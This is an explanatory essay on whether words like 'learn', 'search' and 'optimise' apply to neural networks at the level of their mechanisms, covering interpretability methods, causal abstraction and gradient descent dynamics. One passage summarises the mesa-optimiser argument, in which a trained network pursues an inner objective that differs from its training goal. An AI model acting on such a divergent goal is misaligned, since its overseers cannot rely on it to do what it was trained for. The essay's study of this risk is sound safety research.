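# Whether "learning" and "optimising" describe neural networks at the level of their mechanisms

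## What is being claimed when a network is said to learn, search or optimise

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. Large language models are networks of this kind, and so are image classifiers and many programs that play games. Engineers write a training procedure, run it on data and keep the numbers that come out, rather than writing the network's rules themselves. People then say that the network learned to translate, that training searched for a good solution, or that the finished network optimises something, such as its chance of winning. These words come partly from talk about people and animals and partly from older computer science, where they had fairly definite meanings. But every number in a network can be inspected, and at that level the network consists of multiplications and additions. It is not obvious whether the words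 are still accurate at that level, or what they would describe if they were.

### Weights, activations and training

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which are arranged in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. In symbols, it computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W and b hold the weights, f is the fixed function and h is the outgoing list, which the next layer takes in. Each entry of h is the output of one artificial neuron. The numbers computed this way are called activations, and they vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

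Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the strict sense given in Shanahan's *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a large language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design whose distinctive component is the attention head. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the text. At each position, an attention head computes a relevance score for that position and every earlier one, then adds an average of the information at those positions, weighted by the scores. The model's weights determine how the head computes these scores, which are activations because they change with the text. Each layer adds its result to the list instead of overwriting it, and after the last layer a final set of weights turns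 the list into a score for every possible next token.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures error on the training data. For a language model, the loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The usual training method, gradient descent, computes how the loss L would change with each weight w, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. Training repeats this many times on fresh batches of data. Engineers normally freeze the weights afterwards, so running the network only computes activations from an input, and the next user gets the same network.

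### Three things the words can describe

When someone says "it learns", "it" may mean the training process, which includes the data, the loss, the update rule and the changing weights. It may also mean the trained network processing a single input with fixed weights, such as one pass from a board position to a move. Or it may mean the trained network working through a long prompt. A language model given twenty worked examples of an invented task in its prompt will often do better on the twenty-first than it did on the second, even though its weights haven't changed. A model that writes at length also takes its own earlier text as input, so a computation can extend over many passes.

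*When Context Sticks* (2026) attributes a two-loop account of learning to the work on GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model. In the outer loop, gradient-based training on a broad range of tasks changes the weights. In the inner loop, the model adapts to the examples in its prompt. "The model learned it" could therefore refer to either loop. For example, a model learns French grammar in the outer loop, and it learns the layout of one customer's invoices in the inner loop from three samples in the prompt. An experiment on one loop may provide no evidence about the other.

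"Optimise" can cause the same confusion. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the purpose someone optimised a system for from the goal, if any, that the system itself optimises for. Gradient descent adjusts an image classifier to reduce its error, but on this view the finished classifier generally just computes a label.

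### Task, procedure and implementation

Even when it is clear which of these someone means, we can describe it at several levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level, or task, is the problem a system solves. The algorithmic level, or procedure, is the representations and steps it uses to solve the problem. The implementation level is the parts that carry out those steps.

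One of Marr's own examples was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total not to depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods, and this and similar expectations define the task as addition. They don't determine the procedure. A register could add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it could convert everything to binary first. Either procedure could run on toothed wheels or on transistors. Descriptions of the task, the procedure and the hardware can all be true of one machine, and a person who knew every wheel in it might still not know that it added.

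Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a neural network, can compute every activation exactly and can intervene anywhere, but do not understand the system. Papers differ on where Marr's levels fall in a network. Ku and colleagues place the study of single units and of circuits (sets of components that work together to produce a particular behaviour) under implementation, by analogy with neuroscience. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve implementation for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, and treat an account of the network's internal steps as a claim about procedure. Their usage is more convenient here because "the network searches" is a claim about steps, and researchers test it by examining the network's internals.

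Researchers can learn a good deal about a network at the level of the task, without examining its activations. Ku and colleagues recount an experiment in which GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because the number 30 appears more often in ordinary text. "It predicts likely text", which is what training rewarded, describes this behaviour better than "it counts".

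### Two definitions of learning

Psychologists have disputed the meaning of "learning" since at least the 1930s. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a count of more than 50 definitions across psychology, neuroscience, ecology and computer science, and they identify a central disagreement over what learning produces. Under functional definitions, it produces a change in behaviour that comes from experience. In machine learning, that change is usually improvement on a task. Applying a functional definition doesn't require looking inside the system, so it works equally well for a rat and a program, but it has trouble with a system that has stored something and not yet shown it in behaviour. Structural definitions instead treat learning as producing a change inside the system, and Lövdén and colleagues give changing connection weights in a neural network as their example. They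 think that definition is too narrow to serve several sciences.

Training normally satisfies both definitions, although an individual weight update can leave behaviour unchanged or make it worse. A single pass with fixed weights satisfies neither. Long prompts are harder to classify, because performance improves with the examples but no weights change. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that this fits the mathematical definition of learning, but grants that the model does not explicitly encode the observations in the prompt.

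Lövdén and colleagues propose a definition that combines the two, under which a system learns when processing information from its environment changes its properties in a way that alters both what it could do and how it reacts to that information. This definition may not settle whether a model learns from examples in its prompt. The activations from the early examples remain available while the model works on the later ones, and they alter its reactions. But they vanish when the conversation closes, so it is unclear whether they count as properties of the system. An earlier definition that Lövdén and colleagues quote requires a "relatively enduring change", which would count against calling this learning, but their own definition has no such requirement. Two people could therefore agree about every activation in the network and still disagree about whether the model learns from its prompt.

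### Two definitions of optimising, and a distinction

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic". A system can never meet it through behaviour alone. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it runs no algorithm. The optimiser was the person who looked through possible designs and chose that one. If behaviour were enough, every object would count as an optimiser, because any object perfectly maximises the objective of doing whatever it does.

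"Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses optimisation inside networks because it bears on safety. The paper calls the training process the base optimiser, and a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser. The inner optimiser's objective can differ from the one used in training. In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and lead to different behaviour only when a maze has blue doors and a red object that is not a door. It is a separate question whether we should expect training to produce inner optimisers at all. The paper also concedes in a footnote that it assumes a link between internal search and coherent goals, and that search may turn out to be neither necessary nor sufficient for such goals.

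They also use "search" loosely. They count learning algorithms as optimisers on the grounds that these algorithms search the space of possible weights. But plain gradient descent holds one setting of the weights at a time and adjusts it slightly to reduce the loss. When people say that a program looks ahead, they usually mean that it represents several candidates, evaluates them and chooses by the result. If that is what searching means, gradient descent is at best a borderline case.

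Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* drops the requirement on internal structure. It defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². At x = 1 the slope, 4x(x² − 2), is −4, so a step size of 0.001 moves the estimate to 1.004, and later steps carry it to 1.41421. If the estimate is overwritten with 3 while the program is running, it still reaches the root, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint takes the basin to include every number that the variable can hold, which is too broad. A start at −1 leads to the negative root, a start at 0 halts the program at once because the slope there is zero,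 and from 100 each step overshoots by more than the last. The program still fits the definition, since Flint also holds that every basin has an edge.

On this definition a tree is an optimising system, and so, weakly, is a ball rolling into a valley. A network that identifies faces in a single pass is not, which agrees with what Hubinger and colleagues say of image classifiers. Flint also says it does not always make sense to ask which part of a system does the optimising. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but it would be odd to call the liver an optimiser of income. Some systems do divide into parts this way. A robot that moves a vase is separate from the vase, and a tiny change to the robot's memory can make it take the vase somewhere else. Flint calls this retargetability, and a ball in a valley lacks it.

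Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, thinks that "optimisation" covers two different things. A selection process can try out candidates, get feedback on each and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, has only one path through the world, and every action along it matters. Selection is defined by what happens inside a process, while control is mostly judged from outside, by how well the process performs. (Demski's "selection" is broader than the biological term, since it includes gradient descent as well as evolution.) Demski offers no formal definition, and ends up suspecting that the distinction is between ways of analysing a system rather than between kinds of system.

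### A thermostat and a chess program

A thermostat does not learn, on either definition, because it behaves the same way on its thousandth day as on its first. The same is true of a conventional chess program that runs through thousands of continuations and scores the resulting positions by a fixed formula.

The thermostat is not an optimiser by the standard of Hubinger and colleagues. It may well store its target temperature explicitly, but it switches the heating on when the reading is low, without comparing candidates. The chess program is a very clear example of an optimiser.

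Flint's definition reverses this. The room with its thermostat moves from a wide range of temperatures to a narrow band, and returns there after someone opens a window. The chess program fits the definition less well while it is working out a single move. If someone overwrites its record of the best move so far when the calculation is nearly done, a simple program will play a bad move, because nothing corrects the error. A wider system that includes the board and the opponent does tend towards checkmate from many positions, provided that the opponent is weak enough. So whether the program belongs to an optimising system depends partly on the opponent, and can't be determined by inspecting the program alone.

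Demski calls the thermostat a controller and the chess program a controller with a selection process inside it, which is the best known way to build a powerful controller. The guided missile, an intermediate case, may represent its target and even model the target's movements, but if it steers by formula, it still does no internal search. Demski thinks systems begin to look like agents at some point before they include search.

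The choice of definition therefore determines what to look for in a network. If a game-playing network repeatedly recovers from bad positions, that is evidence that it optimises in Flint's sense, but very little evidence that it compares moves internally. A large enough set of heuristics (rules that work on some class of positions without any general procedure behind them) might recover just as well.

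### What one can find on opening the system up

Examining a network's mechanism can confirm, narrow or replace a higher-level description of it. Suppose someone claims that a cash register adds, and an engineer opens it to check. If she finds an adding mechanism, the claim is confirmed. If the mechanism works up to 9,999.99 and then starts again from zero, the claim is true only within that limit. If she finds only a stored list of totals for the hundred most common baskets of goods, "it adds" must be replaced with "it looks up totals", even if every receipt so far has been correct.

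The claim that GPT-4 counts needs at least to be narrowed. Other claims need to be replaced. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. "Recognises fish" may fit nearly all of such a model's answers on anglers' photographs and still be wrong about how it reaches them. In such cases, the verdict applies to a claim at a particular level. The register with the list performs its task correctly for a hundred baskets, but the claim about its procedure is wrong. A formal test is needed to decide how closely a network's internal steps must match a procedure before the network counts as carrying it out.

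The fact that a network consists of matrix multiplications does not show that it doesn't really learn or search, though many people would draw that conclusion. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. Describing a system's operations in less abstract terms cannot by itself show that the system lacks a capacity, because those operations, suitably organised, may be what the capacity consists in, just as the register adds although none of its wheels does. Shanahan once denied that a bare language model has any real knowledge, on the ground that it fundamentally only predicts sequences, but complained in a later paper that readers took this for reductionism, and wished that a similar sentence had said "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to".

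Failing to find learning in a single neuron therefore does not refute the claim that a network learns. Learning, on either definition, is a change over time, and a neuron in a trained network is one term in a fixed calculation. Search would not appear in a single neuron either, because it would be a relation among many activations. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated features, and that some representations may spread over more than one layer, so the neuron is often the wrong unit to examine. None of this supports the claim that a network does search. Millière and Buckner insist that such questions are empirical, and that general facts about untrained models cannot decide many of them.

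The empirical work relies on a few methods. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to recover information from a network's activations, for example which piece is on a given square of a board. Its success shows that the information is there, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and that the network may not use the information. Ablation removes a component, or sets its output to zero, to see which behaviour depends on it. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies chosen activations from one run into the other and checks how the output changes. If copying activations from the run on "The capital of Italy is" into the run on "The capital of France is" changes the answer from Paris to Rome, those activations carried information about the country. The logit lens takes the activations after an earlier layer and converts them into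 next-token scores in the same way that the network converts its final activations. This gives a rough idea of what the network would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Probing and patching support claims of different strength. A probe may recover a later move from a chess network's activations, but this doesn't show that the later move influences the one the network plays now. Patching can show that influence. To show search in the strict sense, a researcher would also have to find representations of alternative moves in the activations, an evaluation of each, and a choice that changes when the evaluations change.

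## When a network counts as carrying out a described procedure

An engineer could find out whether a cash register adds or looks up stored totals by interfering with the mechanism halfway through a sale. If the register adds, and she removes a 1 that it has just carried into the tens column, the total should be ten too low. A register that looks up totals has no carry to remove. So the description "it adds and carries" predicts the effects of interference, and those predictions can be wrong even when every receipt is right.

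The theory of causal abstraction applies this idea to neural networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it takes for any system, such as a network or a brain, to carry out a computation.

### Intervening at two levels

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. We can treat a neural network as a causal model whose variables are its activations, and a procedure as one whose variables are its intermediate results. To run a model, we set the inputs and apply the rules in order. To intervene on it, we replace one variable's rule with a fixed value and run the rest as usual. Activation patching is an intervention in which the fixed value comes from a run on another input.

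Comparing a network with a procedure requires a translation. The translation assigns a group of network variables to each variable of the procedure, and specifies which activations in the group stand for which value. Some network variables may have no counterpart, since the procedure leaves out detail. The translation also covers interventions, so if a pattern of activations stands for "yes", forcing the group into that pattern counts as setting the procedure's variable to "yes".

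The procedure is an abstraction of the network if two routes always give the same result. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the activations that come out. Or we can translate the intervention first, make it on the procedure and run the procedure. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the procedure, i is an intervention on the network, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The equation has to hold for every intervention that the translation covers. It also has to hold when nobody intervenes, so the network and the procedure must agree on ordinary runs.

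### A network with thirteen variables

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and nonhuman animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one matches. Two circles beside two squares get a yes, as do a circle and a star beside a square and a moon. Two circles beside a square and a moon get a no. The obvious procedure first sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise, and sets B₂ in the same way for the second pair. It then answers yes (C = 1) if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

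The network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, then two hidden layers of four units and one output, which makes thirteen variables. Its weights give the first hidden layer these values:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

So h₁ and h₂ are both zero if the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 if it doesn't. Units h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer computes

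k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,

and the output is y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄). (At least one copy of the paper lacks the minus signs before 0.99, but the example needs them. With +0.99 the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, which translates into the wrong answer.)

In the translation, B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal, and C is 1 when y is zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the procedure. The table shows ordinary runs on two inputs, then a run on the first input with h₃ and h₄ patched in from the run on the second.

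| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, so C = 0 |
| Input 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, so C = 0 |
| First input, h₃ and h₄ from the second | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ set to 0, so C = 1 |

Both ordinary runs output "no", and the patched run outputs "yes", as the procedure predicts. The patch copied the fact that the items in the second input's last pair differ, and the rest of the network combined this with the first input's first pair. The patch can't have copied the answer itself, because neither input produces a "yes" in its ordinary run.

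The match holds for every patch of this kind. The second layer depends only on the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, each of which is 0 or 1 on ordinary inputs, so there are only four cases to check. The match would fail, however, if an intervention set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, which no input does. The translation would classify the pair as matching because the two numbers are equal, while the network would process it as differing. Geiger and colleagues therefore let a translation be undefined for some activations, and here it must be undefined for those that no input produces.

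### Why trained networks need new coordinates

They built this network by hand, whereas training tends to spread each piece of information over many neurons. In earlier work, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the same task and could not find groups of neurons that behaved like B₁ and B₂.

Suppose one neuron carries B₁ + B₂ and another carries B₁ − B₂. Patching either neuron alone disturbs both B₁ and B₂. But half the sum of the two neurons is B₁ and half their difference is B₂, so a researcher can convert the activations to these coordinates, replace one coordinate and convert back. This conversion rotates and rescales the axes. A rotation was enough to find the two-stage procedure in the trained network.

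Researchers usually find the rotation by distributed alignment search. They pick a procedure and a layer, then use gradient descent to adjust the rotation until patches in the new coordinates have the effects that the procedure predicts. They score the result by its intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of patches on held-out inputs after which the network gives the procedure's answer.

 

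The translation is now also trained, so a powerful enough one might perform some of the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. This risk did not arise with the hand-built network.

### If any translation will do

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a version of this problem. They argued that if carrying out a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost any object carries out almost any computation. The usual reply was that the object's parts must also affect one another as the computation specifies, both normally and when something interferes with them. Causal abstraction includes this requirement.

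It turns out not to be enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible translation of each layer is acceptable, every network implements every algorithm, given five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
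- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

The last condition limits the result to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. Even so, the result would remove most of the content from the claim that a network carries out a particular procedure. A chess network that met the conditions but had only memorised its moves would count as searching if some search program chose the same moves.

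Roughly, the proof works because a layer that loses no information still identifies the input exactly. An unrestricted translation can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable would have, and after a patch it can select activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem shows that such a translation exists, but not whether training could find it.

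Their experiments suggest that people often could. They trained small networks on the two-pairs task, with each object represented by four numbers, and compared rotations with a flexible non-linear translation, itself a reversible neural network of ten layers. With the non-linear translation, intervention accuracy for the two-stage procedure was nearly perfect in every layer. With rotations, it fell substantially in the third layer, which might look like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. The non-linear translation also gave over 80% accuracy in untrained networks with random weights.

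They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Each text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The candidate procedure checks the order in which the names appear and chooses a name accordingly. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet the non-linear translation reached 100% intervention accuracy on models of every size when their weights were still random. These models did not satisfy the theorem's last condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover.

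Rotations gave more plausible results. On the largest model, their intervention accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. This could be a reason to allow only rotations, or linear translations more generally.

### Linear translations can mislead too

A researcher who allows only linear translations could miss a procedure that a network carries out, because some networks store information in forms that no linear translation separates. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a direction among the activations encodes the symbol and the size of the activations encodes its position.

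The restriction also allows some spurious matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that no competent speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A model of English will normally have one direction in its activations that varies with the subject's gender and another that pushes the next verb towards singular or plural. There is no reason for the model to connect the two directions, but a translation can treat them as a single variable. Patching in the value from a sentence about a woman then pushes the model towards "are".

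Sutter and colleagues used alignment search to find such a translation in a Pythia model with about a billion weights. It consisted of a rotation followed by a free linear adjustment of just two coordinates. They also proved that a suitable linear translation exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, relative to the spread within each group, and the second direction affects the output strongly enough.

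The second case is more worrying than the first, since nobody would seriously propose that verbs agree with gender. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units make 11 and a 1 carries into the tens. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such two-digit sums right, and other researchers had considered it plausible that it represents the carry. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the zero carry from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The same kind of translation produced changes like this, which appeared to confirm that the model represents the carry.

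But when Sutter and colleagues removed the two coordinates, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random coordinates left accuracy at about 99.1%, so there may be a small real effect, and networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component. I think it is more telling that a similar translation could use the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, since a carry in ordinary addition is always worth ten.

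### Many explanations of one network

Studying individual neurons, with no change of coordinates, might avoid these troubles. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can build this function from simpler ones in several ways. For example, it could compute "at least one" and "not both" and then require both to be true.

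They first looked for circuits that still compute exclusive-or when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Next they started from two candidate algorithms instead, and looked for neurons where patching had the predicted effects. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

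As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the count, but not to one.

Exclusive-or on two inputs has only four distinct cases, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so it rules out few explanations. A richer task should rule out more. They still found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, although those layers were also tiny. Some of the explanations also differ only in where they place the same algorithm, which matters less to someone asking only whether the network searches. But two different algorithms passed the same test in the same network, which is a problem for anyone who claims to have found the one it uses.

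Méloux and colleagues suggest that the lack of a unique explanation may not matter if the aim is to predict or control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities and make identical predictions. The suggestion is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about every case of interest. But explaining a network's behaviour as search will probably lead to different predictions about unfamiliar cases than explaining it as recall of stored answers.

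### New inputs and simpler descriptions

Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result but keep a permissive definition of implementation. Every translation that passes the test gives a researcher a way to control the network in the procedure's terms, at least in principle. They think a good explanation has to do more than pass the test.

They consider a circuit that computes the answer to the two-pairs task from all four inputs in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the record. A translation can still turn this circuit into the two-stage procedure. "Setting B₁" then means both fixing the unused record and rewriting the rule for the answer so that it ignores the first pair. On their definition the circuit implements the two-stage procedure, though they doubt that we would want to explain its success that way.

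They mainly ask that an explanation predict behaviour on new inputs. If a child handles shapes and faces by the two-stage procedure, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also manage a pair of shapes beside a pair of arrows. If she fails, the procedure was the wrong account of her competence, or at best a narrow one. The thirteen-variable network can be tested the same way. With inputs of 200, 0, 1 and 0, both pairs differ and the answer should be yes, but the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no. When both pairs differ, the network goes wrong if the difference in one is more than 199 times the difference in the other. "It compares the two relations" is therefore true of the network for inputs of 0 and 1, but needs to be qualified for numbers in general.

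The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a similar objection to causal abstraction itself. It describes an abstraction that passes the formal test on a limited range of inputs but makes wrong predictions on a wider range. The post argues that the abstraction therefore didn't correctly describe the computation even on the limited range.

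Testing on new inputs exposed some of the spurious matches. In a further experiment with the Pythia models, Sutter and colleagues (2025) fitted the non-linear translation on one set of names and tested it on another, and intervention accuracy was low. But the new inputs must differ from the fitting data in a relevant way. The same translations had succeeded on unseen sentences with familiar names, and the false link between gender and verbs also worked on sentences held back from the fitting.

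Another reply is to prefer the simpler description. Suppose a network follows the two-stage procedure except on one input, where it errs. Strictly, it implements a different procedure that includes the exception. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler procedure may still explain more. It also lets us say that the network represented the pair wrongly, which the exact description does not, because it treats the exception as part of the procedure. Simplicity is less helpful for choosing between close rivals. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject an explanation because it involves one more neuron than another, and in their experiments simplicity did not identify a single best explanation.

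### Predictive gain and working parts

In "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern is really present in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description gets some items wrong. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. Someone who follows the gliders can predict what will happen with far less work than someone who updates every cell, but risks an error when a glider runs into something. Such patterns can be combined to build a computer, which Dennett points out could play chess. An observer could then predict the states of a vast number of cells by working out the best move, although the rules of the grid cover only cells and their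 neighbours.

This supports using words such as "search" for a network made of multiplications, provided that the words help us predict what it does. It also suggests that an elaborate translation is part of the description and should count towards its length. If the translation takes as much effort to specify as the network, calling the result a two-stage procedure doesn't shorten the description. Dennett allows that two people may find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that both patterns may be real, so he would presumably be less troubled than most people by the 45,543 readings of one small network.

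In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), the philosophers of mechanism Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a final one. On their account, an explanation of how a signal crosses the gap between two nerve cells has to identify the chemical that one cell releases and the receptors it binds to on the other. A formula that perfectly predicted the second cell's response would describe that response but not explain it.

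By this standard, the false link between gender and verbs fails because only the researcher's translation connects the two directions. Both directions exist in the model, and one can intervene on each, but the explanation also needs an activity in the model that leads from the first to the second, such as a layer whose weights change the number of the verb according to the gender of the subject.

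The two standards suit different claims. Predictive gain may be enough for a claim about a network's task, such as "GPT-4 predicts likely text", but on its own it is weak support for a claim about procedure, such as "this network searches".

### Questions for a claim about learning or search

We can test a claim that a network learns or searches by looking for the parts of that procedure inside the network. Search requires candidates, evaluations of them and a choice between them. Learning from a prompt requires something inside the model that the examples change and that later answers depend on. The mapping from the network's internal states to these parts should be simple enough that it could not have supplied the parts itself. We can check this by fitting the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights, as Sutter and colleagues did with the Pythia models. If the mapping also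 succeeds there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of what training produced.

We can also test whether interventions have the effects we would expect if the claim were true. If a chess network compares moves, then lowering its evaluation of the move it was about to play should make it switch to the next best, and raising its evaluation of a poor move far enough should make it play that move. Removing the parts that supposedly make the comparison should damage the behaviour, unless the network has another way to produce it. We should use both kinds of test, because the carry in Llama passed a patching test but did badly on a removal test.

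The claim that a network carries out a procedure should also predict its behaviour in new cases, and rival claims should predict something different. For example, a network that recalls stored positions and a network that looks ahead may play equally well on familiar positions. They should play differently where the move that usually works loses to an unusual reply, because only the network that looks ahead can find that reply.

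## What a training step does to the weights

Researchers have to work out what procedure a trained network carries out, but they already know the procedure that trained it because people wrote it. Each step of gradient descent replaces every weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss L with respect to w, and η is the step size (also called the learning rate). Whether this amounts to descending the loss, or to optimising anything, depends on what happens over many steps.

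### One weight, then two

A network with a single weight w predicts wx, and its one training example has x = 2 and the correct answer y = 4. The loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², and its slope is (wx − y)x. If w starts at 0, the loss is 8 and the slope is −8. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.8 and the loss falls to 2.88. With a step size of 0.6, w moves to 4.8, past the correct value of 2, and the loss rises to 15.68.

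The slope gives the right direction in both cases, but it describes the loss only at the starting point. The curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes with w, is x² = 4 everywhere here. With a step size of η, each step multiplies the distance between w and 2 by 1 − 4η. At a step size of 0.1 the multiplier is 0.6, so the distance shrinks. At 0.6 it is −1.4, so w lands on alternate sides of 2, further away each time. At 0.5 it is −1, so w alternates between 0 and 4 forever. In general, gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss like this one converges only if the curvature is below 2/η.

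In a network with more weights, backpropagation finds the slope for each weight by working backwards from the error. Suppose the network first computes h = ax and then predicts bh, with a = 1 and b = 3. For the same example it predicts 6, so the error is 2 and the loss is 2. The slope with respect to the prediction equals the error, 2. The prediction is b times h, and h is 2, so the slope for b is 2 × 2 = 4 and the slope for h is 2 × 3 = 6. Since h is a times x, and x is 2, the slope for a is 6 × 2 = 12. In a deep network the program repeats this layer by layer, adding up the contributions wherever a weight affects the output by several routes.

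Backpropagation computes, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved alone. These rates are often described as each weight's share of the error, but they don't add up to the error, and training moves all the weights at once. With a step size of 0.05, changing only a (to 0.4) cuts the loss from 2 to 1.28, and so does changing only b (to 2.8). Changing both cuts it only to 1.55, because the combined change overshoots.

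### The edge of stability

The two-weight network can fit its example in many ways, since any a and b whose product is 2 give the right answer. But the curvature differs between them. It is 20 at a = 1 and b = 2, and 65 at a = 0.5 and b = 4. With several weights the curvature also depends on the direction of movement, and these figures are for the most sharply curved direction. Researchers call this maximum the sharpness. (Formally, it is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.)

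Traditional analyses of gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, so that every step lowers the loss. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness in networks trained on the whole data set at every step, which removes the random variation between batches. It usually rose until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or slightly above that value. They trained one small image classifier with a step size of 0.01, so its limit was 200. When its sharpness passed 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, with each swing larger than the last, as w does at a step size of 0.6. After about 215 steps the loss jumped, but it then went on falling over the long run, with many short rises. The researchers found the same behaviour in other image networks and in a transformer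 trained on a small language task.

Smaller steps would avoid this, but training would take much longer. For one standard image network, Cohen and colleagues calculated that training with steps small enough to avoid it would take at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a larger step size finished in 329. They also tried continually resetting the step size so that the loss would fall at every step, but this did worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss.

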